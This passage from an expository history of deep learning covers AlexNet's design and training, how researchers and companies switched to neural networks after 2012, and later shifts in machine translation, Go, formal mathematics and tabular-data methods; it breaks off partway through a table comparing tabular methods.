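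That is probably also why the wins persuaded so few people. Road signs are flat and rigid, and each image came with a box marking where the sign was. The networks processed the signs at 48 by 48 pixels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of real photographs, the group cut the best error rate from 18.5% to 11.2%, but those pictures are 32 by 32 pixels and cover only ten categories. Someone who believed that neural networks were good at digits, but that real scenes needed carefully designed features, could see all of these tasks as little different from recognizing digits. It didn't help that the road-sign contest was part of a neural-network conference and that the group's paper reached the main vision conference only in June 2012.

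### AlexNet, layer by layer

Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever were graduate students of Hinton's in Toronto. Their 2012 paper with Hinton, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, describes a network with eight layers of learned weights. Its input was the colour values of a 224 by 224 pixel image, with only the average image subtracted.

| Layer | Contents | Weights |
|---|---|---|
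| 1 | 96 filters of 11×11 pixels, moved four pixels at a time | 35,000 |
| 2 | 256 filters of 5×5 | 307,000 |
| 3 | 384 filters of 3×3 | 885,000 |
| 4 | 384 filters of 3×3 | 664,000 |
| 5 | 256 filters of 3×3 | 442,000 |
| 6 | 4,096 fully connected units | 37.7 million |
| 7 | 4,096 fully connected units | 16.8 million |
| 8 | 1,000 outputs, one per category | 4.1 million |

Max-pooling follows layers 1, 2 and 5. The last layer produces a total zₖ for each category k, and the softmax function turns the totals into probabilities:

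P(k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Training adjusted AlexNet's weights to raise the log probability of the correct category, and backpropagation carried the error signal back to the 11×11 filters in the first layer. The labels therefore shaped all eight layers, whereas they affected only one layer in the Fisher-vector method.

AlexNet's five convolutional layers hold less than 4% of its 60 million weights, but removing any of the middle ones raised the top-1 error by about two percentage points. This is good evidence that depth mattered and not just size. The design was broadly LeCun's, and Understanding AI finds few architectural differences between AlexNet and his 1998 document reader, which had seven layers and 60,000 weights, a thousandth as many as AlexNet.

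The network was too big for the memory of one graphics card, so Krizhevsky and colleagues split it between two Nvidia GTX 580s, gaming cards with three gigabytes each, and put half the filters on each card. To save time, the cards exchanged results only at certain layers. As a side effect, in every run the first-layer filters on one card came to detect mostly edges regardless of colour, while those on the other came to detect mostly colours.

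The computer processed 128 images at a time and then changed each weight w by a step v:

v ← 0.9v − 0.0005εw − ε ∂E/∂w
w ← w + v

The first term, momentum, keeps nine tenths of the previous step, so steps in the same direction build up. The second, weight decay, pulls every weight slightly towards zero. The third is ordinary backpropagation. The step size ε began at 0.01, and the researchers manually divided it by ten whenever progress on the validation images stopped, which happened three times. Training made about 90 passes through the 1.2 million photographs and took five to six days.

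That is about an hour and a half per pass. Cireşan's group needed 3.4 hours for a pass through fewer and much smaller images of Chinese characters. The networks and training procedures differ too much for a strict comparison, but the figures suggest that Krizhevsky's graphics-card code, which the team published, was a contribution in its own right.

### Preventing the network from memorising the photographs

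AlexNet had 60 million weights, but its 1.2 million training labels contained only about 12 million bits of information, since picking one category out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits. Hinton had used the same arithmetic in 2006 to argue for pretraining. AlexNet's designers expected pretraining to help but left it out "to simplify our experiments", and relied mainly on data augmentation and dropout to limit overfitting.

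Data augmentation creates extra training examples by altering existing ones in ways that keep their labels correct. The elastic distortions of handwritten digits were an early example. Krizhevsky and colleagues stored each photograph at 256 by 256 pixels and trained on random 224 by 224 crops, half of them mirrored, which multiplied the number of possible training images by 2,048. They also imitated changes in lighting by randomly shifting the colours along the directions in which colours vary most across ImageNet. The CPU prepared the new images while the graphics cards worked on the previous batch, so augmentation added almost no time to training.

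Dropout switches off hidden units at random during training. For each training image, every unit in layers 6 and 7 has a 50% chance of outputting zero and taking no part in backpropagation. Because a unit can't depend on any particular other unit being active, it has to learn something useful in many different combinations. For testing, all the units stay on and the program halves their outputs. This approximates an average over the enormous number of thinned-out networks sampled during training, all of which share the same weights. Averaging many separately trained networks reliably reduces errors but would have taken months here, whereas dropout only doubled the number of training steps.

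### What each ingredient contributed

The designers tested many of the ingredients by leaving them out. Their figures are in percentage points.

| Ingredient | Measured effect | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Rectified linear units | A small test network learned six times faster than with S-shaped units | Nair and Hinton, 2010 |
| Larger network on two cards | Top-5 error 1.2 points lower than with half the filters on one card | New, though similar to Cireşan's parallel networks |
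| Response normalisation | Top-5 error 1.2 points lower | Adapted from a 2009 method of LeCun's group |
| Overlapping pooling | Top-5 error 0.3 points lower | Small change to ordinary max-pooling |
| Random pieces and mirror images | No figure; "substantial overfitting" without them | Common practice |
| Random colour shifts | Top-1 error over 1 point lower | No earlier source cited |
| Averaging ten pieces of each test image | Top-5 error 1.3 points lower | A form of averaging predictions, a long-established technique |
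| Dropout | No figure; "substantial overfitting" without it | Hinton's group, earlier in 2012 |

Response normalisation divides each unit's output by a quantity that grows with the outputs of neighbouring filters at the same place in the image, so a strong response damps the others. Overlapping pooling takes the maximum over regions three units wide, spaced two units apart.

No single refinement explains the win. On the 2010 test photographs, whose labels were public by then, the network's top-5 error was 17.0%, and the best published Fisher-vector result was the 25.7% of Sánchez and Perronnin. The larger network, normalisation and overlapping pooling together account for at most 2.7 points, if their effects simply add up. Without all three, the error would have been about 20%, still far ahead. (The comparison between one card and two probably understates the benefit of size, because the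 one-card network kept its last convolutional layer at full width.)

The designers ranked the rectified units as the most important feature of the architecture, but there is no figure for how much the units, dropout or the random pieces each added to accuracy. They report that they could not have experimented with networks this large using the older S-shaped units, and that without the random pieces they would have had to use much smaller networks. Because these techniques made the network's size possible, their contribution is hard to express in percentage points of accuracy.

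### The margin in 2012

The team entered the contest under the name SuperVision and submitted several combinations of networks.

| Entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| One network | 18.2% |
| Five networks, averaged | 16.4% |
| One network trained first on all of ImageNet | 16.6% |
| Two of that kind and the other five, averaged | 15.3% |
| Runner-up (Tokyo): several Fisher-vector classifiers, averaged | 26.2% |

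The well-known error rates of 15.3% for AlexNet and 26.2% for the runner-up slightly overstate AlexNet's lead, because two of the seven networks averaged to reach 15.3% had first been trained on about 15 million labelled images in 22,000 categories. With only the contest's own data, AlexNet's error rate was 16.4%. That was still 9.8 points lower than the runner-up's, or about 9,800 fewer errors on the 100,000 test photographs. In 1998, the gap between the best convolutional networks and the best SVM had been about ten digits in 10,000. Even a single network beat the runner-up's combined classifiers by eight points.

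SuperVision also won the contest's second task, in which a program had to name the object and draw a box that sufficiently overlapped the true one. Its error rate was 34.2% on the contest's data, compared with 50.0% for the next team, although Russakovsky and colleagues judge that SuperVision's method for placing the boxes was weaker than the next team's. On a larger set of 10,184 ImageNet categories, the network's top-5 error was 40.9%, compared with 60.9% for the best result published until then. These results make it unlikely that the network was merely tuned to one benchmark.

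In an epilogue to a 2017 reprint of the paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues give much of the credit to the pioneers of convolutional networks, but call Li's data set "the essential missing ingredient". Its absence in 1998 is part of the reason nobody built AlexNet then. AlexNet's win over the Fisher vectors must have had another reason, because every team in the contest had the same 1.2 million photographs.

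## 2012 to 2016: how fast researchers and companies switched

Companies were bidding for AlexNet's designers within two months of its win in 2012, and the groups that then led computer vision moved to deep networks within about two years. The research literature as a whole changed more slowly. Established machine-learning researchers could keep working on their old subjects until about 2015 without losing citations, and deep learning began to spread through most other sciences only around that time.

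### Two kinds of scepticism

Earlier in 2012, the leading computer-vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators. The reviewers objected that researchers could learn nothing about designing vision systems from a paper based on neural networks. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recount this in a prologue to the reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*.

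Most vision researchers then believed that people had to design vision systems by hand, from a detailed understanding of the task, so they valued papers that taught other designers something. The SIFT descriptor reflects a decision about what matters in a patch of an image, and other researchers can examine that decision, borrow it or improve on it. A network that learns its filters from labelled photographs may work better, but a designer may learn nothing from it. No neural network could have met this standard, however good its results, because researchers objected to the method itself.

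Krizhevsky and colleagues reply that hand-engineering does not scale as well as a general learning procedure. They write that "learning beats programming" on complicated tasks that combine many noisy cues, given enough data and computation. They wrote this after their win; in early 2012 nobody had yet shown it on a large collection of ordinary photographs.

Jitendra Malik, a prominent vision researcher at Berkeley, was a sceptic who set a condition that neural networks could meet. He told Hinton that vision researchers would be convinced only by results on the real-world data sets they used themselves. They regarded MNIST and CIFAR, where neural networks had done well, as toys. Malik likes to think that the conversation helped to inspire AlexNet.

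Malik was in the audience when the AlexNet team presented its results at a workshop in October 2012. Everyone was impressed, but people disagreed about how important the result was. AlexNet could name the main object in a photograph, but it might not help with harder tasks, such as finding every object in a street scene. Other groups might fail to reproduce the result. Researchers had also long worried that backpropagation might settle on a poor solution. Both sceptics and believers went back to their laboratories to test these doubts.

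### The contest after AlexNet

In 2012 SuperVision was the only team in the ImageNet contest with a deep convolutional network. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority of entries used one in 2013, and almost all teams did in 2014. The number of teams rose from 24 in 2013 to 36 in 2014, so part of the change came from newcomers who had never worked on the older method. The 2013 winner, Clarifai, was a new company that Matthew Zeiler founded after a doctorate in neural networks. Following individual established groups is a better way to see whether they changed their minds.

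Andrew Zisserman's group at Oxford came third in the 2012 ImageNet competition with Fisher vectors. In 2013 Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Zisserman kept the Fisher vectors but stacked them in layers, as in a deep network, so that the output of one encoding became the input to the next. The layered version did much better than ordinary Fisher vectors, and combining it with a convolutional network did better still.

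For the 2014 contest, Simonyan and Zisserman relied on convolutional networks alone. Their design, VGG, has up to 19 layers of weights where AlexNet has eight, and all its filters are 3 by 3 pixels. Three such layers in a row cover a region of 7 by 7 pixels, the same as one layer of 7 by 7 filters. If every layer takes in and puts out C channels, the two options need

3 × (3² × C²) = 27C² weights for the stack, and 7² × C² = 49C² for the single layer

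so the stack is smaller, and it applies the rectified unit three times instead of once. VGG came second in naming objects and first in locating them. The group had gone from Fisher vectors to one of the best networks in the world in two years.

Malik's group took up the question of whether AlexNet's success would extend to object detection, in which a program has to draw a box around each object as well as name it. In November 2013, 13 months after the workshop, Ross Girshick, Jeff Donahue, Trevor Darrell and Malik released R-CNN, which works in three steps:

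1. An existing vision program proposes about 2,000 regions of the image that might contain an object.
2. R-CNN stretches or squeezes each region to a fixed size, and a network of AlexNet's design turns it into a list of 4,096 numbers.
3. A linear SVM for each category scores the list.

PASCAL VOC, the field's standard detection test, had too few labelled images to train such a large network from scratch, so Girshick and colleagues first trained it on ImageNet and then continued training it on the VOC images.

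Detection is usually scored by mean average precision, which rises when a program finds more of the objects and falls when it raises false alarms. On the 2010 version of the test, R-CNN scored 53.7%, and the best earlier system had scored 40.4%. A more informative comparison is with a system that scored 35.1% using the same kind of proposed regions, but with hand-designed features and a non-linear kernel SVM. Since the proposals were alike, most of the gap of almost 19 points must come from the learned features. R-CNN also kept many of the older methods, including the region proposals and the SVM, so vision researchers could use a network without discarding everything they knew.

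Researchers found AlexNet's success easy to reproduce. For *The Affective Growth of Computer Vision*, Su and Crandall asked vision researchers to write a true story about recent changes in their field, and 56 did so. One remembered trying a deep network and, thirty minutes later, getting results 10 to 20% better than the previous model's, then bouncing back into an adviser's office "with a silly grin". Others described the years before 2012 as hopeless, with only incremental progress. The respondents volunteered, and people with strong stories were probably more likely to reply. Still, the half-hour experiment contrasts sharply with the guess of the French researcher, quoted earlier, that five laboratories in the world could get neural networks to work. The AlexNet team had published its code, and anyone with a gaming card could test the method on their own problem.

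### Why one contest result counted for so much

In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls "a lot of stigma around deep learning". He says that striking results on a benchmark everyone understood began to change minds, and that without such benchmarks the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning, or might still not have accepted it.

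In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) trace the authority of benchmarks to a change in how the American government paid for AI research. They interviewed 45 people, including managers at the defence research agency DARPA. Until the 1980s, DARPA gave a few leading researchers millions of dollars with little oversight, and its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work. One history of the programme describes managers looking for signs of nervousness in speakers and watching how other grant-holders reacted.

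In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager, proposed awarding a grant by competition. Researchers would build programs for the same task, DARPA would test them on new data, and the most accurate program would win. Everyone had to share their methods. The first competition, in 1987, was in speech recognition. A rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University competed against a hidden Markov model from BBN Technologies. Linguists had dismissed hidden Markov models as "dumb engineering", and years of argument had not settled the matter. BBN's statistical model won narrowly, to general surprise. The next year DARPA invited five more teams, and the statistical approach won decisively.

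Competitions spread to information retrieval and vision, and a top score gradually became necessary, though not sufficient, for publishing at the main machine-learning conferences. By 2012, researchers could agree on how to count errors even if they disagreed about what a good theory of vision would look like.

Koch and Peterson argue that this favoured deep learning, because a benchmark measures accuracy and ignores nearly everything else a scientist might value. The SVM's theory linked accuracy to simplicity. Another theoretical framework of the 1980s, "probably approximately correct" learning, also required a method to use data and computation efficiently. Early machine-learning papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so methods that learned from little data got credit for it. Tables of final scores later replaced most of these plots. *The Social Structure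 of Scientific Evaluation*, which covers the same history, adds that benchmarks rewarded the accuracy of large networks, which in turn were so opaque that it became harder to judge them by anything except a benchmark.

Shared tests explain well why the field accepted the result so quickly, but they don't explain well why neural networks won. Researchers had been competing on such tests for 25 years by 2012, and for much of that time other methods did as well as neural networks or better. Winning a contest was also not enough by itself to persuade the field. Cireşan's group had won several in the previous year and a half, and few vision researchers changed course. ImageNet had more influence because vision researchers already regarded it as their own test, and AlexNet's margin was too large to put down to luck or tuning.

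Some researchers still shared the reviewers' complaint of 2012 five years later, though it could no longer keep neural networks out of a conference. In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht accepted an award at NIPS for their work of ten years earlier on training kernel machines efficiently. In their speech they recalled how the conference's "rigor police" had kept them honest in 2007, and compared deep learning to alchemy. LeCun was furious, but did not claim that deep learning had the theory they were asking for. He repeated the old objection to choosing methods for their theory, which he compared to looking for lost keys under the street light.

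### Companies buy the researchers

Krizhevsky said of the weeks after the contest, "We started getting acquisition offers very quickly" (interview quoted in Ahmed and Wahed, 2020, *The De-democratization of AI*). Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever formed DNNresearch, a company with three people and no product, and auctioned it in December 2012 during the NIPS conference at Lake Tahoe. The bidders were Google, Microsoft, the Chinese search company Baidu and DeepMind, then a small London start-up. Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million, or almost $15 million per person, and sold to Google.

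In May 2013 Google launched a search function that let people find their own unlabelled photographs by content, such as "flower" or "beach". It used a network modelled on AlexNet. Google's engineers reported that the network had twice the average precision of the other methods they had tried.

| Event | Date | Months after the October 2012 workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Google wins the auction for DNNresearch | December 2012 | 2 |
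| Baidu sets up its Institute of Deep Learning | January 2013 | 3 |
| Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever join Google | March 2013 | 5 |
| Google launches photo search | May 2013 | 7 |
| Facebook hires LeCun to start an AI laboratory | December 2013 | 14 |
| Google buys DeepMind | January 2014 | 15 |

Press reports put DeepMind's price between $400 million and $650 million. The company was best known for a network that learned to play Atari video games, so by then buyers were paying for deep learning in general, not just image recognition.

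Google took seven months to bring the new method into a vision product, compared with about a year in speech after the Switchboard result, even though speech engineers had to replace only one component. Vision was faster partly because Google had opened its deep-learning laboratory, Google Brain, in 2011 and already had people and software for training large networks. Google also had less to replace in vision, since searching unlabelled photographs was largely a new feature, while voice search had millions of users who would have noticed a mistake.

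Companies kept hiring faculty for years. Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 faculty members who left North American universities for companies between 2004 and 2018. Su and Crandall's respondents were surprised that companies also competed for interns. But one complained that everyone in the laboratory now had to work on company projects with weekly deadlines, and that most students hated it.

### When companies began to publish more

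Companies hired quickly, but their effect on published research took longer to appear. Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer-science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten covered AI, and the other 47 covered subjects such as software engineering and mobile computing, where deep learning had mattered less. Before 2012, companies had a similar share of papers in both groups.

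To estimate what would have happened without deep learning, the study compared each AI conference with a weighted mixture of the other conferences that matched its record up to 2012. It counted papers with at least one company author. For papers from 46 large technology companies, the AI conferences each averaged 44 more per year than the mixture predicted.

The gap was small from 2012 to 2014, became large only from 2016, and reached about 180 papers per conference in 2019. Ahmed and Wahed link this delay to hardware, citing OpenAI's finding that few researchers trained models on graphics processors before 2014. The time needed to hire and train people could also explain the delay, and the figures are not enough to separate the two explanations.

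Two checks support the method. It shows no effect when the shock is dated to 2009 or when software engineering is treated as the affected field. But the count includes every paper with a company author, whatever its subject, so some of the growth after 2016 may come from companies drawn into other kinds of AI research by the general excitement that deep learning had started.

The 50 highest-ranked universities published about 40 more papers per AI conference each year than the comparison predicted. Those ranked from 201 to 300 together published about 14 fewer than predicted, and those from 301 to 500 about six fewer. Most of the companies' additional papers had university co-authors, usually from the top 50.

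Ahmed and Wahed also compared the vocabulary of abstracts at AAAI, a general AI conference, from 2012 to 2018. Terms such as "convolutional neural network" and "deep learning" weighed most heavily in the companies' abstracts. Lower-ranked universities wrote more about support vector machines, feature selection, Bayesian methods and computational cost. Ahmed and Wahed conclude that these universities lacked computing power. The universities may also have lacked people who knew how to train the networks, a skill that Ahmed and Wahed describe as poorly codified and hard to pass on. Because the comparison pools all seven years, it shows that these universities kept using the older methods, but not for how long.

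### How long the older methods lasted

The best evidence on the whole field comes from Koch and Peterson, who searched 90,000 papers published at 14 leading AI conferences between 1993 and 2018 for keywords of five approaches, and estimated how often new papers on each appeared. SVMs had risen quickly in the mid-1990s, and Bayesian methods had become serious competitors in the 2000s. Papers on deep learning rose sharply in 2013, only a year after AlexNet. Papers on the other approaches continued to appear at roughly the same rate, but their share shrank as the field grew.

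Keyword counts do not follow individuals, so they cannot show why these numbers stayed flat. Most established researchers may have kept their existing methods while newcomers took up deep learning, or the established researchers may have switched and others taken their places.

*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) followed 5,359 individual researchers who had published at NIPS or ICML, the two leading machine-learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012, and tracked their papers there until 2022. It used a language model to score, from 0 to 100, how similar the titles and abstracts of each person's papers in a given year were to that person's earlier work. The average score was about 41. A researcher who applied deep learning to an old problem would therefore score lower than one who kept both the problem and the method.

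From 2013 on, researchers who stayed closer to their earlier work received fewer citations. On average, ten more points of similarity to earlier work went with a citation rank 1.8 percentile points lower among papers at the same conference that year. The gap was close to zero from 2013 to 2015, then grew to 2.8 points by 2022. Researchers who stayed closer to their earlier work also published more, with ten more points of similarity going with about 0.28 more papers a year. Continuing a productive line of work on kernels was therefore a reasonable choice for several years after AlexNet.

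Bao and colleagues also report that previously successful researchers, mainly the prolific ones, adapted more slowly. Each additional paper in the previous year was associated with about three more points of similarity, compared with only 1.5 for moving from the bottom to the top of the citation ranking. Researchers who worked with long-standing collaborators also changed less. Age does not explain the pattern, because neither output nor citations fell with seniority.

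The similarity score compares a researcher's earlier and later work, whether or not that work used the older methods. Somebody who had worked on neural networks since 2003 and carried on would count as highly persistent, while somebody who moved from one kernel problem to a very different one would count as adaptable. Bao and colleagues found that people whose earlier work was already close to deep learning published more after 2013, and may have changed direction slightly less. The citation penalty for persistence is small and depends on how it is estimated. Declining interest in a researcher's topic accounts for about a fifth of it. When Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of similar researchers, the persistent ones published 0.84 more papers a year, but the difference in citations was too small to distinguish from chance.

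Many members of the group also stopped appearing at these conferences. The data contain 1,398 active researchers for 2012, 791 for 2013 and 588 for 2015. Some of this drop is due to the study's design, which adds no new researchers after 2012. Some researchers also moved to ICLR, a conference that LeCun, Bengio and others founded for deep learning in 2013. Those who left had mostly published less and been cited less before 2013 than those who stayed.

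The conferences changed along with their authors. Bao and colleagues identified the 50 topics that ICLR emphasised most compared with the two older conferences, NIPS and ICML, and found that these topics became steadily more common at both over the following decade. Researchers could also overlook older work. One of Su and Crandall's respondents saw a poster that repeated research the respondent had done five years earlier. The presenter said, "I don't read any paper before 2015".

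Outside computer science the change came later and is harder to date. *Deep learning, deep change?* (2018) sorted papers on the preprint server arXiv with topic modelling, a technique that groups documents by the words they share, to map where deep learning research was growing. In *Deep Learning in Science* (2020), Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier searched the Web of Science, which covers journals in every discipline. They used 30 search terms that a program had learned from 197,439 abstracts, and found exponential growth across all the sciences. But their terms include "multilayer perceptron" and "artificial neural network", which scientists had used for small networks since the 1980s. "Neural network" occurs about 403,000 times in their collection and "deep learning" about 24,000 times, so much of what they counted may have been the older kind of network.

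*From inference to prediction* (2026) shows that since 2015, the number of papers using deep learning and AI has grown faster than scientific output overall in all four broad domains, including the health and social sciences. Linear and logistic regression, the standard statistical tools for estimating how one factor affects another, have stagnated or grown more slowly than the disciplines that use them. Logistic regression remains firmly established in medicine, where researchers often need to know how much a risk factor matters, which they can't learn from a more accurate prediction.

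## 2013 to 2026: fields where the overtake came later or not at all

By 2014 deep networks had taken over image recognition and most of speech recognition, but AI as a whole did not switch in a single year. Translation switched to them in 2016. Programs for Go and mathematics now combine networks with the search methods and proof checkers of symbolic AI. For tables of mixed data, such as a bank's customer records, networks took the lead only around 2025, and only on small and medium-sized tables.

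### Translation

In 2013 the standard translation program was phrase-based, a descendant of IBM's word-counting method of 1990. It cut a sentence into short phrases, looked up how people had translated each one, and searched for the combination with the best total score. Researchers first used neural networks to supply one part of that score. This helped, but *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) points out that such hybrids inherited the weaknesses of the phrase-based system at their core.

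Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's designers, tried replacing the whole translation system after moving to Google. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) describes one network that reads a sentence word by word and compresses it into a fixed-length list of numbers, and a second that writes the translation from that list. On BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one, the networks scored 34.8 from English to French, compared with 33.3 for a phrase-based system. The score rose to 36.5 when the networks only re-ranked the phrase-based system's 1,000 best candidates, so in 2014 they were still more useful as a component than as a replacement.

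A fixed-length list has to hold a sentence of any length, and early networks translated long sentences badly. Attention, a technique from Bengio's group in Montreal, lets the network look back at the source. Before writing each word, it computes

a = Σₜ pₜxₜ, with pₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here xₜ is a list of numbers representing word t of the source sentence. A small learned network computes sₜ, a score for how relevant that word is to the next word of the translation. The weights pₜ add up to 1. When the program is about to write "law", "loi" usually gets most of the weight.

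The yearly WMT contests show how quickly neural translation caught up. Researchers from the competing teams ranked anonymous translations of news articles, making 542,732 pairwise comparisons in 2015. *Findings of the 2015 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2015) reports that Montreal's neural system came joint first from English to German, but only tenth from Finnish to English. A year later, Edinburgh entered a neural system in eight directions, winning four outright and tying for first in three (WMT, *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation*, 2016). *The University of Edinburgh's Neural MT Systems for WMT17* (2017) reports first or joint first place in 11 of 12 directions among systems trained only on the contest's data.

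Edinburgh's success in 2016 owed much to new training methods. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016), in *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16*, split rare words into smaller pieces so that the network could handle words it had never seen. They also machine-translated news text back into the source language and used the resulting pairs as extra training data. With these and other changes, their systems scored 4.3 to 11.2 BLEU points above their own baselines.

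Sennrich, in *NMT*, a set of slides on the subject, charted BLEU scores from English to German on a single test set.

| | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 20.3 | 20.9 | 20.8 | 21.5 | – |
| Neural | – | – | 18.9 | 24.7 | 26.0 |

The phrase-based score rose by 1.2 points in three years, while the neural score rose by 5.8 points in one. The date of the overtake depends partly on the measure, though. In 2015 the neural system was still behind on BLEU, but human judges ranked Montreal's system joint first in this direction.

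BLEU scores also understated how well symbolic AI could translate. In 2016, a rule-based program from the company PROMT scored only 23.4 from English to German, but the judges rated it about the same as statistical systems that scored 29 or 30. From English to Russian, PROMT's program beat every statistical and neural entry by a wide margin in both 2015 and 2016, about 25 years after IBM had shown how to translate using statistics.

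### Google replaces its phrase-based system

Google began moving its translation service to a neural network in late 2016, two years after Sutskever's paper. Wu and colleagues list three problems that had held neural translation back: it was slow, it handled rare words badly, and it sometimes left out part of a sentence. Their network splits words into pieces, and its search for the best translation penalises candidates that leave out part of the source. Eight layers read the source and eight write the translation. Plain stacks of layers had worked well up to four layers and very poorly beyond eight, so the engineers added each layer's input to its output, which helps the error signal travel back. Training the English–French version took about six days on 96 graphics processors.

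The announcement became known for its claim of 60% fewer translation errors. Bilingual raters marked each translation from 0 to 6 rather than counting errors, and the 60% is the share of the gap in marks between the phrase-based system and human translators that the network closed.

| Direction | Phrase-based | Neural | Human | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% |
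| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 64% |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 58% |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 | 63% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% |

The improvement is consistent but amounts to about half a point or less on a six-point scale. The test used 500 sentences per direction from Wikipedia and news sites. Wu and colleagues describe these sentences as relatively simple, and the raters saw them without context.

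The older method kept its lead where there was little translated text to learn from. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) trained both kinds of system to translate from English to Spanish, using increasing amounts of translated text.

| Training text | Neural (BLEU) | Phrase-based (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million words | 1.6 | 16.4 |
| 24.1 million words | 25.7 | 24.7 |
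| 385.7 million words | 31.1 | 28.4 |

The network overtakes the phrase-based system at about 15 million words of training data. An extra two billion words of Spanish raised the phrase-based system's best score to 30.4, still below the network's.

Neural systems also failed more misleadingly than phrase-based ones when the text was unlike their training data. Given the German for "Look around you", a neural system trained on the Koran wrote "Take heed of your own souls". A phrase-based system trained on medical documents wrote "Schaue by dich around", which is obviously a failed translation.

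### Games: networks inside a search

Symbolic AI had its best-known success in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov by searching through possible sequences of moves. The same approach failed in Go because Go has far more legal moves per turn and no simple way to judge who is ahead. From about 2006, Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a tree of moves and judges a position partly by playing many quick, semi-random games from it. These programs reached the level of strong amateurs.

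DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, kept this search and added two convolutional networks. The policy network, trained first on 30 million positions from human games, gives each legal move a probability P. The value network estimates the chance of winning from a position. At each point in the tree, the program explores the move with the largest

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

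Q is the average result of the continuations the program has explored after that move, and N is the number of times it has tried the move. The program explores a move early if the policy network gives it a high probability, but u shrinks with every visit, so the program drops the move if the results are poor.

Avigad counts AlphaGo among the events that tipped the balance against symbolic AI, and writes that its successor AlphaZero "eclipsed" Deep Blue. But both programs, like Deep Blue, search a tree of moves under rules that people wrote down exactly. They learn which moves to consider and how good a position is, which Deep Blue's designers had to specify by hand. The search also adds a great deal of strength. In its 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, another successor, DeepMind gave the full program an Elo rating of 5,185 and its network without search a rating of 3,055. A lead of 200 Elo points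 already means winning about three games in four.

### Mathematics: networks that write, programs that check

A proof checker such as Lean is purely symbolic. The user writes definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, and the program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results it has already accepted. Writing such proofs by hand is so laborious that for decades few mathematicians did it.

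Neural networks can write mathematical proofs for symbolic software to check. DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with a learning algorithm that used the proof checker Lean. The checker matters because a network can produce a convincing argument with a false step. Lean rejects such arguments automatically, so the network can learn from millions of attempts without a person marking them.

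People disagree about whether this partnership counts as survival for symbolic AI. To Avigad, the rise of neural networks had "felt like an existential threat". He now sees a way to "ride the AI wave", but says logicians still have to show that their methods are needed.

Sun (2026), in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that symbols are becoming less central to how AI works internally and more important as an interface between machines and people. In Sun's view, every model of the world leaves something out and explicit reasoning compensates for this, so learned models need less of it as they get richer. For example, self-driving cars that tracked everything at a junction could do without traffic lights, but pedestrians and regulators would still want them.

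Proof checkers partly fit this picture, since one of their uses is to let people trust a proof that nobody has read. Go fits it badly. A Go program's model of the board is complete, yet search adds about 2,000 Elo points. Explicit reasoning helps there because nobody can compute all the consequences of the rules in advance, and a richer model would not change that. Lean also contributes to the reasoning when a network learns from whether Lean accepts its proofs. Networks have replaced symbolic methods for describing the world, but symbolic methods still do part of the reasoning where the rules are exact.

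### Tables and boosted trees

Companies keep much of their data in tables, with one row per customer, patient or machine and columns of different kinds, such as age, postcode and date of last payment. For two decades the leading method was gradient boosting, which Jerome Friedman published in 2001. It combines many decision trees, each of which asks a series of questions about single columns, such as whether a customer's income is below 30,000. The program adds trees one at a time:

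Fₘ(x) = Fₘ₋₁(x) + ν hₘ(x)

Fₘ₋₁ is the prediction of the trees so far, hₘ is a new tree fitted to the remaining errors, and ν is a small step size. The result resembles an expert system's list of rules, but the program learns the rules from data, so boosting is a form of statistical learning.

In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* (2022), Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux compared tree-based models with neural networks on 45 data sets of around 10,000 rows, and the trees did better. They explained this partly by networks' tendency to learn smooth functions, while the right answer in a table often jumps at a threshold. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lists four studies from 2021 to 2024 in which networks did better. It also shows that with fewer than 50 data sets, the ranking depends heavily on which ones a researcher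 happens to pick, which is one reason the studies disagree.

TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues published in Nature in 2025, is a network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. Given a new table, it reads the labelled rows together with the rows to predict and outputs the answers without adjusting its weights. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) cites work showing that this can be understood as a soft nearest-neighbour method. On this view, the network compares each new row with the labelled rows, much as a kernel method does, but uses a measure of distance that it has learned.

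Jiang and colleagues ran the largest comparison so far, on 3,030 data sets. They took the best score from each family of methods on the 1,815 data sets small enough for TabPFN.

| Family | Share of data sets won | Average rows in the data sets won |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 31.6% | 6,144 |
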